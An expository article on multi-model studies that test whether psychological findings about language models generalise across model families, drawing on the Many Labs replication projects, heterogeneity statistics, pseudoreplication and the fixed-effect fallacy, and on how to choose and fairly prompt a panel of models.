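# Multi-model studies: testing whether psychological findings about language models hold across model families

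## What is a multi-model study, and where does the design come from?

In a multi-model study, researchers run the same experiment on many language models, usually from several developers and in several sizes. The study shows whether a behaviour first observed in one model also appears in others, and how much its strength varies among them. Psychologists study the same kinds of behaviour in people, such as biases, preferences and the ability to keep track of what somebody else believes. The design also comes from psychology, where the Many Labs projects of the 2010s had dozens of laboratories run identical experiments on their own participants. Multi-model studies use models in place of the laboratories.

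### Language models and findings about them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers arrive at its internal numbers, the weights, by training it to predict the continuation of vast amounts of text from the internet and from books. To write, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of drawing that token is

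pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the experimenter can usually choose. Near zero, the top-scoring token almost always wins; at very high values every token becomes about equally likely. At the common setting of 1, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A model fresh from this training is a base model. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example requests with good responses (instruction tuning), and then usually on human judgements of which responses are better. They can build several assistants from one base model. Alibaba built both Qwen3-4B and the later Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from the same one, and *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which compares 22 models, lists the two separately. Each is a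 model instance, meaning one particular set of fixed weights, and an effect found in one may be missing from the other.

A psychological finding about a model is typically a difference between two conditions. For example, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used short stories in which John puts a book in a box and somebody else moves it to a basket. In one condition John sees the move, and in the other he is away. The story ends with "John believes the book is in the", and the researchers use the model's probabilities for the next word to calculate the log odds, log p(box) − log p(basket). If the model's predictions reflect what John knows, the log odds should be higher when he was away, and that difference is the effect. The researchers wrote 12 such scenarios in 16 versions each, changing which place the story mentions first and last and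 whether John "believes" or "looks", so that the result would not depend on one wording.

An earlier study led by Trott had tested a single model on these stories, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since retired. The new study tested 41. The effect was statistically detectable in 14 of them, always in the expected direction, so a researcher who tested one of the 41 at random would have had about a one in three chance of reporting it. The models may differ less than these counts imply, because a weak effect can easily fall short of statistical significance with 192 passages, and an analysis of all 41 together found a clear average effect.

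### What counts as a family

Trott and colleagues drew their 41 models from five families. They use "family" to mean the models released by one provider, though other researchers use the word differently. Models from the same provider tend to share training methods but differ in size and post-training.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) defines a family as one base model and every model that anyone has tuned from it. It therefore counts a tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B published by EleutherAI as Llama, and EleutherAI's own Pythia as a separate family. SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M are two sizes of one release, but they also count as separate families because neither was derived from the other's weights. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) groups models by line of releases, so Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 are two families although Google made both. Twelve of the lines it lists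 come from only eight developers. Deciding which releases belong to one line still requires judgement. For example, the paper groups releases 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 together as "Llama-3".

The definition of a model family changes how models are grouped. DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 line on text generated by its own much larger model, R1. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* (2025) uses the distilled model as a baseline alongside Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Grouping these four models by developer gives three families: the two Qwen models, the DeepSeek model and the Llama model. Grouping them by pretrained weights also gives three, but the DeepSeek model is now with Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3-8B is on its own. Grouping by line of releases gives four, one for each model.

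So a count of families means little without the rule used to count them. *Written Once, Read Differently* reports four families and treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as one of them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) also reports four but counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately, so its families come from only three developers. The clearest convention is to distinguish family from lineage. A family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, and a model's lineage is the weights it was tuned from or the earlier releases it follows. DeepSeek's hybrid then belongs to the DeepSeek family and has a Qwen lineage. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which tries to recover ancestry from model weights, similarly separates pairs that cross families from pairs in the same series, which share an architecture and training pipeline but differ in size.

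### The Many Labs projects

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) introduces its problem with two imaginary researchers. Josh finds that people under threat do worse on academic tasks. Nina runs the same study at her own institution and finds no effect. Their results may differ because Nina's participants or laboratory were different, or because one of the two researchers got an unusual sample by chance. With two small studies, there is often no way to tell which.

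The remedy is to run one protocol at many sites and ask whether the results differ by more than luck would produce. Suppose that an effect is exactly the same everywhere, and that each site tests 80 people, 40 in each condition. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two condition means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With 40 people per condition, d has a standard error of about 0.22. The sites will report visibly different effects even though nothing about them differs. In symbols, site i observes

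dᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average effect, eᵢ is sampling error and uᵢ is the real departure of that site from the average. Heterogeneity is the spread of the uᵢ, and its standard deviation goes by the name τ (tau). The usual test adds up each site's squared distance from the average, divided by its squared standard error. If the sites do not truly differ, the total, called Q, should come to about the number of sites minus one. The correction can be large. Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective to Assess and Promote*, give an example where the observed effects have a standard deviation of 0.36, of which only 0.11 remains as heterogeneity once sampling error is out.

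The first Many Labs project applied this to 13 effects. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports data from 6,344 people in 36 groups, 25 in the United States and 11 elsewhere. Every group received the same short set of experiments through a web browser. Most of the experiments had two conditions. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a quotation that the experimenters attributed either to George Washington or to Osama bin Laden.

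Ten of the 13 effects reproduced. An eleventh, that imagining contact with a member of another group reduces prejudice, was significant in the expected direction in only 4 of the 36 samples. The paper's discussion section reports eleven successes, apparently including this one. The other two effects did not reproduce at all. A glimpse of the American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint image of banknotes did not make them more supportive of the social system.

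The most important finding for the design is that the size of the results varied greatly between effects and hardly at all between samples. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between groups, was 0.75 when the researchers grouped results by effect and 0.005 when they grouped them by sample. These overall figures could hide particular samples that respond strongly to particular effects, so the team also tested each effect separately. They found real variation between samples mainly in the very large effects, such as anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. The Washington and bin Laden quotation was an exception, for the fairly obvious reason that its effect was stronger in American samples.

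The organisers knew that thirteen effects were a small sample. "But that doesn't mean that 10 out of every 13 effects will replicate," Brian Nosek, one of the leaders, said in Scientific American's *Dozens of Labs Respond to Call to Bolster Reliability of Psychology Research*. Many Labs 2 was larger, with 28 findings, 125 samples and 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. This time the organisers deliberately included some effects that psychologists expected to vary from place to place.

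About half of the 28 findings reproduced, 15 by the ordinary significance threshold and 14 by a much stricter one. The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated in more than 60 laboratories* (2018) reports that findings that failed did so in almost all the samples, while those that held up varied from place to place more in size than in whether they appeared. The Q test for variation between samples was significant for 11 of the 28 effects, and only one of those 11 had an average near zero.

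Experts were poor at predicting where effects would appear. For 12 of the findings, the original authors or other experts had named in advance a feature of the sample or setting that might be necessary for the effect. Klein and colleagues found clear support for one of these predictions and weak or partial support for two others. This record is a reason to be cautious about explanations of why a bias shows up in one company's model and not in another's.

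The spread is low partly because the protocol is fixed. Linden and Hönekopp compared 57 sets of close replications, including Many Labs, with 150 ordinary meta-analyses, which pool studies that use different methods to address one question. Heterogeneity was moderate in the close replications and very high in the meta-analyses. So if two teams test nominally the same bias on different models with different prompts, a disagreement may have nothing to do with the models.

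### Many Labs 2 on a single model

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) used the Many Labs 2 materials to test whether a language model could stand in for human participants. They excluded 14 of the 28 studies, mostly because the designs needed pictures, font changes or comparisons between nations. They ran the other 14 on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, commonly known as GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each at temperature 1.

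They could analyse only eight of the studies. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the eight (37.5%), while the human samples in Many Labs 2 reproduced it in four. GPT-3.5's results also agreed with those of Many Labs 2 in three studies, though in one of these neither found an effect.

In the other six studies, the answers to a key question barely varied or did not vary at all. In one experiment, participants choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50, both offered either for certain or as a 1% chance. Human participants in Many Labs 2 split about evenly in both conditions. All 1,040 runs of GPT-3.5 chose the kiss, 520 in each condition, so there was no difference to test. Park and colleagues call this uniformity the "correct answer" effect. Some of these answers depended on the order of the options. When the team reversed the order, 54% of runs in the 1%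 condition chose the kiss. On a question about political orientation, 99.6% of runs identified as conservative in one order and 99.3% as liberal in the other. In both orders, almost every run chose the last option.

Low variation also distorts the results that can be analysed. People tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. The effect had a d of 0.78 among humans in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. Because d is the difference between group means divided by the standard deviation of the answers, near-identical answers can greatly inflate it. A d of 9.25 therefore does not mean that the model's bias is twelve times as strong as a person's.

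The study covered many findings but only one subject. A thousand runs are a thousand draws from the same set of weights, and they give a very precise picture of GPT-3.5 alone. Suppose a study tests k independently chosen models with n runs each. The uncertainty in its estimate of the average effect across models then has a variance of roughly

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

where τ now measures how much the effect really differs between models, and σ² is the variance from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term. With k = 1 the first term stays at τ² however large n grows, and a single model offers no way to estimate τ either.

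How much testing only one model weakens a claim depends on the claim. Park and colleagues' doubts about models as a general replacement for human participants hold up reasonably well, since the failure of one widely used model is enough to show that not every model is a suitable replacement. The claim that language models in general give uniform answers to contested questions needs evidence from more models. Later studies have tested more: one rerun of Many Labs 2 studies covered four models, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. In that study, Qwen-7B failed to reproduce six of the nine, while Qwen-72B, a larger model from the same developer, reproduced seven. A team testing only one of the two would have formed opposite impressions depending on which it chose.

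### Sites and models

Multi-model studies follow the same logic of comparison as Many Labs. A fixed protocol removes differences of method, so any remaining variation comes from sampling error and real differences between the universities or models being compared. The question about Josh and Nina also applies when an effect appears in a Llama model but not in a Gemma model. The two designs share a weakness too, since Many Labs used the laboratories that volunteered, and model researchers tend to use the models they can download or afford.

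The analogy between sites and models fails at the level of the participant. A site samples a limited number of people, who differ from one another, whereas a model is a single system that researchers can sample without limit. The variation between its runs comes from the random draw of tokens, which the experimenter can turn up or down with the temperature, or bypass by reading the probabilities directly, as in the false-belief study. Sampling error can therefore shrink almost to nothing, and a test like Q will then give a significant result for nearly any two models. Many Labs 2 already had a mild form of this problem. Klein and colleagues warn that I², a popular measure of the share of observed variation that is real, tends towards 100% in very large samples if there is any heterogeneity at all. For models, it is therefore more useful to ask how large the differences are than whether they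 exist.

Model studies are more often limited by the variety of their material than by the number of runs. Running one story a thousand times reveals little about how the model would handle a different story. *Feedback That Backfires* makes the same point about its test items. Many of them come from the same task, so the confidence intervals depend on the number of independent tasks, and the analysis resamples whole tasks rather than single items.

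Models are also less independent of one another than groups of human participants are. Rival models may have learned from much the same text, and some were built from the same earlier model, whereas students in Brasília and Prague have led separate lives. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) cites research in which leading models increasingly converge in their outputs, and attributes this to overlapping training data, similar post-training and the reuse of text written by other models. A model's training data may well include the papers on which an experiment is based, which few participants in Many Labs can have read. Trott and colleagues note that outsiders have almost no means of checking this with closed models. Agreement among ten models may therefore come from one shared source, which is much less likely when ten laboratories agree.

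The main result of Many Labs doesn't carry over to language models either. Its sites differed in country and setting, but they all tested humans, and the average participant in Many Labs 2 was in their early twenties. The models in *Written Once, Read Differently* range from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters and come from developers that use different data and post-training. An intraclass correlation of 0.005 between human samples is therefore no reason to expect a similarly small one between models.

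## To which models should a result apply, and which should be tested?

### What counts as one subject

A researcher can collect ten thousand answers from one model in an afternoon, and it is tempting to report them as ten thousand observations. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication: repeated measurements of one subject enter the analysis as if they came from many. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the cost with a formula from survey sampling, the design effect:

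DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers from each model, and ρ is the intraclass correlation for answers grouped by model. Dividing the total number of answers by DEFF gives the number of independent answers that would estimate the average across models equally precisely. Suppose ten models give 1,000 answers each and ρ is 0.2. DEFF is then 200.8, so the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 50 independent answers. If all 10,000 came from a single model, they would be equivalent to about five.

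In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, Lin (2027) grants that a model's repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from its output distribution. But Lin warns that an analysis that treats these answers as coming from different people will report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

The unit of analysis should be the model for a claim about models in general, and usually the prompt for a claim about one model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single cluster, because those answers share the prompt's topic and difficulty. Counting them separately would make the interval around the estimate too narrow without changing the estimate itself, so a reader would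 have trouble spotting the error.

### One participant, a crowd or a species

Calling a model one subject is already a decision about what kind of thing it is, and researchers disagree about that.

The most common practice is to treat each model as a participant. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, define their field as "treating them as participants in psychology experiments". There is some evidence that models have the stable individual differences this view needs. *Machine individuality* (2026) had models rate words repeatedly on 14 scales. It separated out each model's general tendency to rate high or low and the noise between repetitions, leaving the model's departures on particular words. A model's departures on one scale were predictable from its departures on the other 13, and the pattern was unique to each model.

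Others treat a model as a population, with each answer coming from a different person in it. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tried both views in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. First they compared each model, as a single respondent, with 1,015,342 people who had taken a personality questionnaire. They measured how far it agreed with statements regardless of content, for instance by agreeing with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". People average close to zero on this measure. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5.

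They then treated each model as a population and collected 100 questionnaires from it in each of several set-ups. They had to give the model a persona ("I love to hike", for example) or fix its first answer in advance, because otherwise its answers varied too little for the analysis, even at higher temperatures. The variation therefore came largely from the researchers' own prompts. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) notes that when a prompt supplies only a few demographic facts, it is unclear whether the model is simulating one individual, many superimposed on one another, or a subpopulation. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) warns that reading a model's answers as random draws from a well-defined population "can be deeply misleading". The population view makes most sense when the aim is to simulate people,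 and is much less useful for studying the model itself.

A third comparison is with other species. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) propose studying AI systems as comparative psychologists study animals, since tests built for humans can overrate or underrate a non-human subject. They do not say that each model is a species, but the analogy helps in thinking about how results carry over. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, discusses aflatoxins, compounds that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. To decide which animal humans resemble, toxicologists compared how each species breaks the compounds down, because knowing which was the closer relative could not settle the question. On the relevant steps, human cells behaved more like those of rats. A shared developer or architecture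 is likewise a weak reason to expect a shared effect, unless it bears on whatever produces the effect. This analogy has the same limit as the one with Many Labs sites, because a model instance does not contain many differing individuals as a species does.

Lin concludes that models are neither ordinary participants nor ordinary populations, and that researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions each time. That seems right, but for comparing models, the participant view is the safest of the three because it counts each model as one subject and so doesn't inflate the sample size.

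### Twenty-five models as 25 participants

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) applies the participant view. It tested 25 models and 313 people on sentences with "if" in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Told that "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" and that the lawn has not been mowed, people inferred in more than 88% of cases that Paul did not get the money. This does not follow logically, because Paul might have earned it some other way. Given "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", people inferred in 57% of cases that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

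The statistical analysis gives every person and every model its own baseline accuracy, so each model counts as much as one person, GPT-5 as much as one volunteer from Barcelona. On trials that call for an inference beyond strict logic, a model's odds of giving the expected answer were about 1/33 of a person's (a difference of 3.5 on the log-odds scale). Pooling all the answers as separate observations would have greatly overstated the certainty of this result.

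Still, the researchers treated the human and model participants somewhat differently. Each person saw one of three lists, in one language, and gave 27 judgements, while each model was given all three lists in all four languages and produced 288. The researchers also dropped people who failed too many of the filler questions but kept all 25 models.

A more serious problem is that the average describes hardly any of the models. Twelve of the 25 followed the truth table of formal logic and drew neither inference. Another eight read every "if" as "if and only if", which gives the human answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza. Llama 3.3, for instance, gave the expected answer in 97% of the lawn-type trials and 17% of the pizza-type ones. Falcon 7B showed the reverse pattern, with 6% and 47%. The average would also be different if the panel had included a few more models from either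 the group of twelve or the group of eight.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a general form of this problem, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley retell his main example, which came from a 1964 paper by Coleman, in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). One experimenter believes that people perform some task better with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. There is actually no difference. Each experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests a group of people. The first finds a significant advantage for nouns, while the second, using different words, finds a significant advantage for verbs.

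Neither result is due to chance in the choice of participants. If the first experimenter repeats the study with new people and the same words, she will very likely find the same thing, because she happened to pick easy nouns. Adding participants will only make her more confident. Her mistake is to treat the words as a fixed effect, as though the nouns and verbs she chose were the only ones of interest, when her conclusion is about all nouns and verbs. For that conclusion, the words are a random effect because they are a sample from a larger population, and the analysis has to account for chance in which words were drawn.

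Ball and colleagues show how easily claims about GPT-4 can have the same problem. They gave it lists made up of "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared. With 20 items and the question placed before the list, GPT-4 was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points by the usual formula. Placing the question after the list raised accuracy to 76.2%. Keeping the original wording but replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. So "GPT-4 can count a 20-item list about half the time" is true of one wording and one pair of words. The 4.4-point margin covers only the random choice of lists, not the researchers' other choices.

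The argument applies to models as well as words. Suppose a researcher tests GPT-4o against Llama 3.3 to find out whether OpenAI's models interpret "if" differently from Meta's. In the study by Morosi and colleagues, GPT-4o belonged to the truth-table group and Llama 3.3 to the "if and only if" group, so the researcher would report a clear difference between the two companies' models. A colleague who chose GPT-4o-mini instead would report no difference, because that model interpreted "if" the same way as Llama 3.3. Their results could still conflict even if each of them ran ten thousand trials.

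Morosi and colleagues only partly avoid the fallacy. Their main comparison finds that moving from control trials to inference trials harms models more than people. The analysis behind it lets baselines vary by model but assumes that the harm is equally large in every model. Their follow-up analyses show that models differ a good deal in how they respond to the sentence types, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported figure. But the gap between the harm to models and the harm to people is wide enough that this hardly threatens the conclusion.

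### Is there a population of models?

Clark's remedy requires a population to sample from. His experimenters could in principle draw nouns at random from a dictionary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that nothing comparable exists for language models. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a representative sample of such instances would look like, a question on which the field has no agreed answer. Existing models are also not a fair sample of possible models, because developers built them to serve particular research or commercial interests.

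Researchers who have tested 25 models cannot say what fraction of the relevant population they have covered, or which parts of it are missing. Psychology has, in fairness, managed for a century with samples of Western undergraduates, a parallel Trott acknowledges. But psychologists who test undergraduates can at least identify the people they have left out and test them too.

Trott's argument is about mechanisms, the internal components that produce a model's behaviour. He points out that before asking whether two models share a mechanism, researchers have to decide what would make two mechanisms the same. Behavioural studies mostly avoid this difficulty, because an experiment defines a behavioural effect by its inputs and outputs, which makes the effect easier to match across models. His argument about sampling applies unchanged to behavioural studies.

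Trott's own experiment covers about the narrowest population of models available. It uses Pythia, a series of open models that includes nine versions of each of several sizes, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and Trott tracked the heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged around training step 1,000 in all four sizes he studied. Their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between versions of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Their location in the network varied much more. So even among models designed to be nearly identical, one property of a mechanism can generalise while another does not.

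Some researchers take the lack of a ready-made population as a reason to specify one. Roberts, Moore and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, hold that studying cognitive behaviour in models, as in people, requires a population of a suitable kind and size. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025), on the use of language models in political and social science, lists a clear definition of the target of inference as the first of its minimum requirements. In practice, researchers can get around Trott's problem by stating which models a result is supposed to cover, even if there is no population of all language models to sample from.

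### Four claims of different reach

The narrowest claims are about one model, for example that GPT-5, as OpenAI served it in October 2025, interprets "if" according to the truth table. Testing such a claim requires many differently worded prompts and a record of the exact version, since the weights can change while the product name stays the same. Lin notes that GPT-4 in March may differ substantially from GPT-4 in September. A model with a great many users is worth understanding even if the results apply only to that model. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, considers the objection that knowledge of one model becomes worthless when its successor arrives, and this objection has some force.

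A claim about the models tested, such as "eight of these nine models show the effect", needs a list of the models and a result for each. The models are fixed effects here, so the intervals need to reflect only the choice of prompts and the randomness of the runs, not sampling from a larger population of models. However, researchers may leave the list out of the abstract and write "language models" instead of "eight of these nine models", which overgeneralizes the result.

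Claims about today's assistants are usually what readers care about, and here the population is small enough to write down. A researcher might define it as the main general-purpose assistant of every developer above a certain number of users, on a given date. Suppose that this gives K assistants and that the study tests k of them at random. Survey statisticians multiply the part of the uncertainty that comes from sampling by

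1 − k/K

Testing 15 out of 20 assistants leaves only a quarter of that variance, and testing all 20 leaves none. Researchers studying humans can rarely test so much of their population. The researcher also has to decide how to weight the models. A handful of assistants account for much of the use, so an average that counts every model equally can differ greatly from one that counts every user equally.

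A claim about language models in general covers models that nobody has built yet, which no panel can sample. Researchers could support such a claim by explaining why any system trained to predict text should show the effect, and by testing models that differ in one respect at a time, as the Pythia versions do. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* similarly argues that a fact about what one model can do, without "why" and "under what conditions", is not yet scientific knowledge. Refuting the claim is much easier. One exception disproves the strict version, and several unrelated ones make even a loose version hard to defend.

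### Choosing the panel

Most panels are convenience panels, made up of the models that a laboratory can download or that a single online service offers. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise researchers for choosing prompts in the same way, using whatever wordings are at hand. A convenience panel is adequate for a claim about the models tested, but it causes problems when the researcher compares groups of models within it.

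Morosi and colleagues tested whether openness, architecture or reasoning training predicts accuracy, and found no significant effect of any of them. Open models averaged 0.626 and closed ones 0.668. But one of the 14 open models is a version of DistilBERT, a small 2019 system that answers questions by copying text from a given passage. It scored zero, probably because it could not answer yes or no. Without it, the open models would average about 0.67, which would eliminate the difference. The paper also lists closed models such as GPT-5 as dense (meaning that all the weights are used to produce each token), while noting that developers of closed models restrict access to their architecture. Morosi and colleagues acknowledge that their panel is unbalanced and does not allow strong causal conclusions. Because the groups are so small and the models so varied, the lack of a significant difference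 is weak evidence that openness, architecture and reasoning training have no effect on accuracy.

A better panel deliberately spreads its models over developers, sizes and kinds of training. This is a good way to find out how widely an effect holds, but not why it varies. Four developers, two sizes, base or tuned models, and models with or without reasoning already make 32 combinations. A panel of a dozen models leaves most of these untested, and its large models may also be its newest and most heavily trained, which would make the effect of size hard to isolate.

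Matched pairs are better for explaining why models differ. A base model and the assistant built from it by the same developer differ only in post-training. A small and a large model from one release share most of their data and methods. Qwen-7B and Qwen-72B are such a pair, and they reproduced operations-management experiments to very different degrees. For reasoning, the cleanest comparison uses a hybrid model, which can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, because the weights are the same in both cases. But each pair belongs to one family. If Meta's tuning removes a bias, Alibaba's may not, so a general claim about post-training needs pairs from several developers.

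Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, combined depth and breadth in another way. They asked ten models to rate how winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two focal models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi-K2.5, completed every condition: rating each outcome in a separate prompt, rating with their earlier answers in view, and rating all the outcomes together. Both models also repeated all three conditions with stock prices. Seven other assistants rated only the gambling outcomes, each in a separate prompt. The tenth model was a base model, Llama-3.1-405B.

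The design saves effort by running some tests on only two focal models, so some of its conclusions apply more widely than others. All nine assistants showed diminishing sensitivity when they rated outcomes separately: the step from £1 to £2 changed the rating more than the step from £11 to £12. Eight of the nine also rated gains more intensely than equal losses, unlike humans in the same task. The ninth, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, did so only above about £2. When the focal models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the stronger response to gains disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The findings from separate ratings have some breadth, but this one rests on two models, and Marks and Vollberg rightly describe it as showing that the effect exists.

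Each model was run as 30 simulated participants, which differed in the stimuli they received and in random token sampling. The paper reports that gains outweighed losses in 210 of 270 fits, but these fits come from nine models, so the relevant count for a claim about assistants is eight out of nine.

The base model also rated gains more intensely, and Marks and Vollberg infer that post-training is unlikely to be the only cause. But the panel did not include the assistant that Meta made from the same weights. The closest relative among the nine was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is smaller and was the exception to the pattern. The prompts didn't match either, because the provider withdrew the base model before the main experiment and its data come from an earlier run with different wording. The evidence therefore shows that a model can have the asymmetry without post-training, but not whether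 post-training strengthens or weakens it.

### Open or closed models

Open-weight models are well suited to research because their size is known, anyone can check a result on exactly the same weights, and the weights remain available after the developer stops supporting them. Researchers can also read the model's output probabilities directly, and base models are much easier to find among open-weight models than among closed ones. Closed models can change without notice or become unavailable, as text-davinci-002 did after the first false-belief study.

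Some of these advantages disappear when researchers reach open models through an online gateway. Marks and Vollberg used OpenRouter, which may send requests for the same model to different hosts at different times. Some hosts run the weights at reduced numerical precision, and OpenRouter does not report the temperature that a host applied. Researchers can also lose access to a model, as happened when Llama-3.1-405B was withdrawn. Meta has published its weights, so a laboratory could still run it, but at two bytes per weight they need about 810 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most psychology departments have.

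Closed models are worth testing because they include the most capable systems and the ones most people use. A panel of small open models can badly misrepresent these systems if the effect depends on capability. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which the human-like reasoning biases of earlier models had largely disappeared from the newest ones. Researchers who tested only open models in the wrong range of sizes might report such a bias as a general feature of language models years after it had disappeared from the products people use. Behavioural experiments require only text input and output, so researchers can run them on closed models even if nobody outside the company can examine the models' internals.

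Open and closed models can't substitute for each other. A study that makes a claim about today's assistants has to test closed models, and open ones are useful mainly for explaining and checking the results. If the claim is about the effects of size or post-training, most of the evidence should come from open models.

### Twelve models for one claim

Suppose a team wants to follow up the affect study by testing the claim that today's assistants rate gains more intensely than equal losses when they rate sums of money one at a time. The team also wants to know whether post-training causes this difference. It defines "today's assistants" as the main general-purpose assistants offered on the day of testing by the ten developers with the most users. Its budget covers testing 12 models.

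| Slot | Model | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's main assistant | Very widely used; the affect study covered this developer mostly through small models |
| 2 | Anthropic's main assistant | A major closed developer with its own approach to post-training |
| 3 | Google's main assistant | Gemini-3-flash had the largest asymmetry in the affect study, so a current model shows whether it has lasted |
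| 4 | xAI's main assistant | A fourth closed developer, so that the result does not hang on three |
| 5 | Alibaba's newest open-weight assistant | A current model whose weights others can keep and re-test |
| 6 | DeepSeek's newest open-weight hybrid | Run with and without reasoning, it separates the effect of reasoning from every other difference |
| 7 | Kimi-K2.5 | A focal model in the affect study; if the old result does not return, the new protocol differs in some way that matters |
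| 8 | Llama-3.1-405B, base | The base model from the affect study, this time with the same prompts as the rest |
| 9 | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | The missing partner of slot 8, which isolates Meta's post-training |
| 10 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | The one exception among the nine assistants; with slot 9 it also forms a pair that differs in size |
| 11 | OLMo 2 32B, base | From the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data |
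| 12 | OLMo 2 32B-Instruct | A second base-and-tuned pair, from a different developer |

Only the models in the first six slots test the claim about today's assistants. They are six of the ten assistants in the definition, each from a different developer, and the team should report each result separately as well as the average. The finite population correction would reduce the sampling variance to 40% of its uncorrected value, but it assumes a random draw, and the team chose these six on purpose. It is more accurate to say that the results for the four untested assistants are unknown. The average should exclude the older models in slots 7 to 12, because the claim is about current products and including three Llama models would count Meta three times.

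The team can use the remaining slots to explain the result. If both base models show the asymmetry and both tuned partners show it more strongly, post-training probably strengthens an asymmetry that was already present. If the two pairs disagree, the effect of post-training depends on how a developer tunes its models, and the team would need more pairs before saying anything about post-training in general. To make the comparison within each pair fair, the tuned model should also answer the fill-in prompts that the base model needs. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may pick up the asymmetry from the positive skew of human language, and the team can search OLMo's training text for that skew.

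Testing a different claim would require a different set of models. To learn whether the asymmetry arises in any model that learns from ordinary text, the team would do better to drop the commercial assistants and train small models on texts that vary in how positive their language is. For the panel in the table, the team should run the four closed models first and within a few days of each other, because their developers may replace them before the study ends. It can run the models with downloaded weights later.

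## How can one experiment be given fairly to different models?

The team in the last example has chosen twelve models and now has to ask each one to rate how winning or losing a sum of money would feel. The team can easily send the same words to all twelve, but those words reach the models through different software, under settings the team may not control, and some replies may not contain a rating.

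### What can differ when the prompt is identical

Before a question reaches an assistant, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Each model family has its own markers, and its assistants were trained to answer within them. Researchers should therefore use each assistant's own template and write a plain version of the task, such as an unfinished sentence, for the base models. Testing a base model's tuned counterpart on both versions doubles its runs, and the plain version puts it in conditions unlike those of its post-training.

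Some models need a different format. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They changed the format only for Centaur, a base model that its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Following the developers' advice, the team enclosed each answer option in special markers. Centaur then completed the questionnaires, but it followed instructions too poorly in the accompanying writing tasks, so the team left it out of the analysis of those tasks.

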